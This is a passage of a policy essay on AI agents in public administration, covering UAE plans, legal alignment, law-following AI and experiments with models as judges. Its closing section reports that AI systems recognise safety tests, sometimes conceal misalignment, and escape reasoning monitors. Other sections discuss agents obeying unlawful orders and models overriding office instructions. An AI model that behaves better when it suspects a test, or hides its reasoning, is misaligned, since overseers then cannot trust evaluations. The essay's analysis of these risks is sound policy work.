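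A sensible rule would be based on how much harm an action can do before someone reverses it. An agent could collect documents, fill in forms and renew an uncontroversial licence without prior approval. An official would have to approve any refusal, fine or visa cancellation, much as Canada's visa triage system leaves every refusal to an officer. The agent should also not pass an unconfirmed refusal to another department, because an official who later corrects the café licence may not know that the cook's visa depended on it.

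### Whether reviewers can keep up

Al Gergawi wants the 80,000 trained employees to be able to do the work of 800,000. An official who handles 20 files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, but only 2.4 minutes if she becomes responsible for 200. Agents would save her some work by gathering the documents, but to catch the mistaken identity she would still have to open the record of the fine and compare it with the applicant's details. The earlier experiments on human review suggest that she might not do this reliably even with more time.

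Checking a sample is more realistic, but it monitors the agent's overall performance rather than catching every mistake. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a week and 1% of them are wrong. An official who carefully checks 500 at random can expect to find about five of the 100 mistakes. That is enough to estimate how often the agent fails, and it could expose a recurring fault like Robodebt's averaging within days. About 95 other people would still have a wrong decision unless they complain or the ministry traces the fault and reopens similar cases.

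Review after the fact therefore needs someone who can stop the agent quickly. The decree-law lets the Cabinet decide who is responsible for supervision. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) presents the new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data as the body leading the government's AI plans, so if the Cabinet chose it, the authority would be supervising a programme it also promotes. The Cabinet can also make special rules for a particular body or sector on a proposal from the head of the federal body, whom the government may judge on speed.

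### The government's case and its critics

The government expects agents to reduce costs, work around the clock and offer services before people apply for them. Al Gergawi argues that AI gives employees time for more creative work, and Al Hashimi sums up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". According to The Week, agents carry out and coordinate tasks while officials set priorities and judge consequential matters. The case for agents is strong for tasks such as sending renewal reminders or handling missing documents, because applicants save time and mistakes are usually easy to correct. A central programme could also introduce the same safeguards in every ministry at once, whereas Canada's departments have been bringing their older systems into compliance one by one.

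Critics doubt that written principles will control the agents. Experts in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) want governance to move from policy documents to operational controls. The Week warns that it may be hard to determine who is accountable when an agent acts across several systems. The decree-law keeps each authority responsible for its own powers, but the visa office could still tell the café owner that the licensing office caused the problem, while the licensing office says the fine came from someone else's database.

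LCRS Politica's *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* reports broader concerns from two Oxford researchers about an earlier Emirati plan to have AI help write laws. Vincent Straub said that models still invent things and are not reliable enough to trust. Models have improved since then, but an agent with a low error rate can still harm many people if it handles enough cases. Keegan McBride said that the autocratic UAE has had an "easier time" adopting sweeping digital government. The lack of opposition that makes adoption easier could also make a bad system harder to stop. Even in democratic Australia, Robodebt survived almost three years of heavy public criticism.

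A simple operational control could stop the café agent from issuing a refusal until an official had opened the underlying record and entered her own reason. The software would also log how long she took. If officials began approving refusals within seconds, the system would stop sending them new cases until the ministry had assigned more reviewers. This would slow the agent down, so a minister judged on speed is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily, but the Cabinet could require it in the general rules it still has to write.

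## Language models: instructions, law and the values behind a ruling

The United Arab Emirates' decree-law bars AI from replacing an authority's discretion but lets it analyse a case and recommend a result. That recommendation depends on the priorities built into the system. For COMPAS and Smart Check, developers set those priorities in a formula designed for one kind of task. If the housing office uses a general language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots and agents, the model's priorities are ones its developer gave it for many other uses, from homework to programming. Those priorities may conflict with the office's instructions or with the law.

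### Where a model's priorities come from

A developer first trains the model to predict text from a large collection that includes statutes and court decisions, then refines it with feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. Increasingly, another AI model picks the answer instead. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list choices that organisations make in this process, such as whom to hire as raters, what guidelines to give them and how to settle their disagreements. If most raters like sympathetic answers, the model may learn to side with applicants without anyone deciding that it should.

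Developers also write a document, called a constitution or model specification, that describes how a model should behave, and they use it during training to judge the model's answers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks rules in a "chain of command" and requires the model to comply with applicable law. But it illustrates a principle like "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, so much of the principle's meaning depends on training.

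The housing office adds its instructions last, usually in a system prompt, which is text the model receives with every case. The office may also train the model further on its own past decisions, which could pass its caseworkers' prejudices on to the model. The applicant normally sees none of this. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to the specification and system prompt in use, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

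### One application, conflicting instructions

Suppose a father and daughter apply for the housing allowance with a monthly income of 1,930 euros, 30 euros over the limit. He pays 210 euros a month for his daughter's treatment, which her insurance doesn't cover, and he is about to fall behind with the rent. The statute lets the office waive the limit "in cases of hardship". The system prompt permits the model to recommend a waiver only if the applicant has received an eviction notice, and caps waivers at 20 a month. He has no eviction notice, and the office has already granted 20 waivers this month. The developer's constitution requires the model both to follow reasonable instructions from the organisation using it and to avoid serious harm to vulnerable people.

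The office's instructions lead to a refusal, while the developer's concern for vulnerable people supports a waiver. The statute requires neither, because the waiver is discretionary. But in many legal systems an authority with discretion must consider the individual case, so a cap that applies regardless of the facts may be unlawful.

The model should follow the statute first and the office's lawful instructions second. Requiring an eviction notice is harsh, but if a court would accept the policy, the office can adopt it and has to defend it. If the model quietly recommended more waivers because its developer had trained it to be kind, an unelected company would be influencing how the state spends its housing budget. The cap looks unlawful, so the model should not apply it, but it should not grant the waiver by itself either. It should leave the case open and report the conflict to a named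 official.

The developer can still reasonably refuse to let any customer use its model to lie to applicants about their right to appeal, because no honest office needs to do this. Such a limit restricts how the office can use the product without deciding who gets an allowance.

### Training a model to respect the law

Kolt and colleagues propose legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They argue that law is a more legitimate guide for a model than a company's own document, because in a democracy it comes from a public process and courts test it in real disputes. They treat following the law as a minimum, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and they don't want legal alignment to replace rules that make companies and authorities liable.

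The most direct way to use law is to have a system follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same work, even if those rules don't formally apply to software. The housing model would have to consider the father's circumstances because a caseworker would have to.

Law also has methods for reading unclear rules. Judges compare a case with earlier ones, apply standard rules of interpretation and ask what a provision is for. A model could read its own instructions the same way. If the prompt allowed waivers for "urgent need", the model could check which needs the office had accepted before and what the waivers are meant to achieve.

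Finally, legal institutions can serve as a model for how AI systems should relate to people and to each other. Kolt and colleagues' main example is the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Such an agent may act only within the authority it has received, must sometimes ask when an instruction is unclear, and can pass work to a sub-agent only under certain conditions. These rules would suit the Emirati plans, in which one application may pass through several departments' software.

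A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a system follows the law well enough for its job. For the housing model, the main claim might be that it never recommends a refusal that the statute forbids. That would rest on narrower claims, for instance that it calculates income correctly and reports unlawful instructions. Evidence for the claim about instructions might include 500 test cases with an unlawful cap in the prompt and attempts by outside experts to get the model to apply the cap. An assessor can then challenge each step, perhaps by pointing out that all 500 test applications were neatly written, unlike real ones.

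Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems in high-risk fields could need certification from a government body or an approved third party before anyone uses them, and that testing would continue afterwards. This would go well beyond the EU's AI Act, which lets the developer of a benefits system certify its own work. The tests are still at an early stage. Most measure how well a model performs legal tasks, not whether it obeys the law while doing something else.

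### When the government gives an unlawful order

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) concentrate on agents that hold government power. They worry about "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever instructs them and will break the law when doing so helps that person and seems safe. Better control over models does not remove this danger, because a perfectly obedient agent also carries out unlawful orders.

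Human officials are less obedient, which protects the public. They may refuse an unlawful order on principle, or because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit. A head of state who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom might refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues also show how replacing a human official with an AI system could leave a victim without a legal remedy. In their scenario, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden wants to make an example of him and forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If the warden is an AI system, he can't sue it, because the relevant statute covers only a "person". He can't successfully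 sue the medical staff either, because they believed the note was real, and he may be unable to sue the state, because some American states have almost complete immunity from such claims.

They mainly propose keeping an agent out of such a post until it has passed an evaluation of how reliably it follows the law. The agent would still serve its superiors, but within legal limits. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of the proposal, finds an existing legal model for this in Spain's entities without legal personality.

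A duty on the agent would not help the prisoner much, since the agent has no money. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen, and that courts could set aside such agents' orders. The prisoner would need a similar law in his state. Without one, law-following design might make injuries like his less common but would not compensate him.

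### Who interprets the law, and what if it is unjust?

Suppose Australia's Department of Human Services had ordered a law-following agent to send the Robodebt notices. The department acted as if income averaging were lawful, and an agent that accepted its superiors' reading of the law would have sent them. An agent that relied on its own reading might have refused, and in this case it would have been right. But an equally independent agent might adopt an eccentric reading of tax law and stop collecting taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents acting on "radically unorthodox" conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order.

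O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the AI agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring improper influences such as a bribed judge. This might have worked against Robodebt, since a tribunal had rejected income averaging many times. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute could require agents to reject those interpretations. Relying on courts also creates a risk that a single judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent with one ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues would give such disputes to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country.

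Kolt and colleagues answer the objection that law is unclear by pointing out that all instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including a developer's constitution. Law at least has precedents and courts to settle disputes. That is a good reason to prefer law to a company's document, but courts may take years, and the agent has to do something in the meantime. When the law is seriously in doubt and a wrong decision would be hard to reverse, the agent should wait for a person to decide.

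A law can also be clear and unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about cases such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political influence to change it. Letting a system choose which laws to obey would undermine their equal application, but a system that never resists removes a protection that citizens and officials have sometimes provided by disobeying. International human rights law is one possible standard. The Dutch SyRI case shows that it is useful but hard to apply. The statute authorised the system for years before a court found that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and an agent would have had to reach that conclusion before the court did.

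Conflicts between countries' laws are easier to resolve for a housing office, which applies its own country's law wherever the servers are, than for a credit agency with customers in several countries. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the developer, the deployer, the user, the servers and the people affected as possible criteria for deciding which country's law applies, and ask who should have the authority to choose among these criteria. Lawyers already have rules for such conflicts, and testers can check whether a model applies them correctly.

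Even the right law can cause problems if an AI agent enforces it without exception, because legislators often write rules expecting officials to overlook some violations. For example, a caseworker may accept a form that arrives a day late because the applicant was in hospital, while an agent that follows the deadline exactly would reject it.

### A war crimes appeal for GPT-4o

Experiments can test how strictly a model reads the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. Comparing the versions allowed the researchers to see how much each factor influenced the result.

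*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compares GPT-4o's rulings with those of judges and law students in the same experiment. The judges responded to sympathy and were less bound by precedent, while GPT-4o, much like the students, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to change this by asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

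They see this as a limitation because they assume that experienced judges are generally better at judging than students. But sympathy may not be what makes judges better, and it could be unfair to a defendant whom the file happened to portray badly. The sample of judges was also small, about eight for each version if each judge saw only one.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later test on choice of law, the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from published opinions, which give the official legal reasons for a ruling and leave out whatever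 else influenced the judge.

The largest comparison, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, whereas GPT-4o had not become less rigid in the earlier experiment.

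This would be a serious defect in handling the father's application, because a hardship clause calls for that balance. A system prompt that began "apply the statute" might lead to a refusal, while one that began "decide what is just" might lead to a waiver, so whoever wrote that line could decide thousands of cases without reading any of them. Katz and Zamir's three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may strike the balance better.

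### How stable the verdicts are

Katz and Zamir also found that models vary far less than people, which supports the argument that automation makes decisions more consistent. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentences, with every model it tested staying closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study treats that average as a minimal standard of accuracy, but a model can do well by this standard and still be biased. If five judges impose two, three, four, five and six years, their average is four, and they differ from it by 1.2 years on average. A model that always imposes five years differs from it by only one year, but is too harsh every time if four is right.

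How much different models agree seems to depend on the task. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which studied how people and models fill gaps in contracts, found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across model families and differently worded prompts. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found considerable disagreement when models judged Korean customer-support conversations against a written rule. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models from different companies scored 0.71 when the rule was in English and 0.55 when it was in Korean. Asking the models for reasons before the verdict raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.64. These were not legal rulings, but if English and French versions of a rule have a similar effect, two Canadians with the same facts could get different answers.

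The models also differed in how literally they interpreted what people wrote. In 36 cases, the customer had only hinted at a circumstance that called for an exception. Depending on the model, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. A housing applicant who explains a 90-euro payment by writing "that was Tom, we're even now" implies that it was a repayment, but some models might still count the money as income.

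Some answers even change when the same model gets the same question again. In the contract-reading tests of *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different answers to the same question in six to nine of every 90 comparisons, depending on the setup. The study also warns that a model can consistently repeat the same error, as Robodebt's formula did.

### Who should write the values

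Developers now write most of the instructions that language models follow. They know their models best and can correct a problem quickly, but their staff are a small and unusual group. O'Keefe and colleagues recall the controversy in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images of people more varied. Those pictures were embarrassing, but a similar attempt to correct for bias in a benefits office could change who receives money without any vote on the change.

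Developers also have to decide which value prevails when two conflict. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's first constitution gave Claude little guidance on this, a shortcoming the revised version tries to fix. OpenAI's chain of command ranks the rules, but deciding when a model should put one value ahead of another is still difficult.

A public authority might want a model that ranks human control first, accepts shutdown and fails a task rather than work around the rules. If the housing model can't open a record it needs, it should leave the application undecided rather than guess. But the ranking alone doesn't settle which human should be in control, and in the prison example the person in control could be the one who wants the medicine stopped. A code for government use should therefore require an agent to refuse unlawful orders and still let its superiors switch it off, since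 it can do both.

Public consultation could make a developer's choices more representative. Kolt and colleagues cite projects that drew principles from public deliberation but describe them as exceptions. The main weakness of consultation is that whoever runs it can choose which advice to follow. In Amsterdam's Smart Check project, the city accepted welfare recipients' advice on the model's inputs but ignored their advice to stop. It also matters who is consulted, because a country's tenants and taxpayers have a special claim to decide how it spends its housing budget that a developer's customers around the world lack.

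A legislature has the strongest claim to choose the values behind a ruling, because voters can replace it and courts can review what it does. But it works slowly, and no statute can specify how to weigh every family's troubles. Its claim would also weaken if AI systems wrote much of the law meant to restrain them. Kolt and colleagues warn about this circularity, and the United Arab Emirates' plan for AI-assisted legislation makes it less hypothetical.

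For the hardship clause, parliament should decide what the waiver is for, and the office should turn that purpose into instructions for the model. It should publish the instructions and invite comments before using them, as it might with guidelines for its staff. Tenants' groups could then object to the eviction-notice rule, and a lawyer could challenge the monthly cap before anyone lost an allowance because of it. The developer would still have to publish its own specification, because the office can't otherwise tell whether it conflicts with the office's instructions.

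### Tests that a model may recognise

Legal alignment and law-following AI both rely on testing a system before it gets any power. Such tests are less informative if the model suspects that it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in actual use. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were in a safety test, and other studies in which systems sometimes concealed their misalignment.

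A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose an agent refuses unlawful orders 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test cases, its measured refusal rate is about 98%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of cases in actual use, its refusal rate there is about 81%. The assessor could look separately at the test cases in which the agent didn't suspect a test, but these would be only 25 of 500 cases, too few for a reliable estimate.

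A model that detects a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside one, but assessors can't easily find out whether it does. They can check the reasoning that a model generates before its answer for statements that a case looks artificial. Kolt and colleagues warn, however, that such monitoring is often unreliable and doesn't adequately explain why a model produced its output. A model may therefore have detected a test even if its written reasoning contains no mention of one.

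The housing office could make its tests more realistic by putting old applications through its ordinary software, with the usual spelling mistakes and missing pages, so that they closely resemble live ones. It could also have officials check a random sample of live cases and compare the error rate with the test result. A large difference would be a reason to suspend the model, even if it were certified. Until the office has that comparison, the model should only draft recommendations, and an official who has read the file should make the decision.
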